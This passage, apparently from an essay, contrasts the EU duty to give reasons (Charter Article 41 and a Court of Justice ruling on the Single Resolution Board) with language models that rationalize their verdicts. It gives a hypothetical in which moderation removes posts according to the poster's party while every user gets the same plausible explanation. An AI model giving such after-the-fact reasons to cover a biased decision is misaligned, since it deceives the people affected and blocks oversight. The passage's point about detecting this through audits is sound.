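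EU law on public bodies deals with rationalization in another way. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, reproduced in *The Right to Good Administration*, requires the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. *Staff Matters 36* (2026), a newsletter from the staff union Union Syndicale, reports a dispute over the decision of an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, not to reclassify an employee. A lower court had allowed the agency to complete its inadequate reasons during the case. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the statement of reasons must make the deciding body's reasoning clear to both the person affected and the court reviewing the decision.

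This rule makes it harder for an official to come up with better reasons after someone complains. It wouldn't do much to stop a language model from rationalizing a verdict, because the model can do so within a second of producing it.

Appeals may not expose the problem either. Suppose a platform removes the unemployment claim when one party's supporters post it and leaves it up when the other party's supporters do. Everyone whose post is removed receives the same sound explanation about 4.1% and 6.0%, and anyone who appeals on the facts will lose. Finding the bias requires comparing decisions across many posts, or changing the posters' names and running the system again. The people who receive the explanations can't do that, so the platform or an outside auditor would have to.
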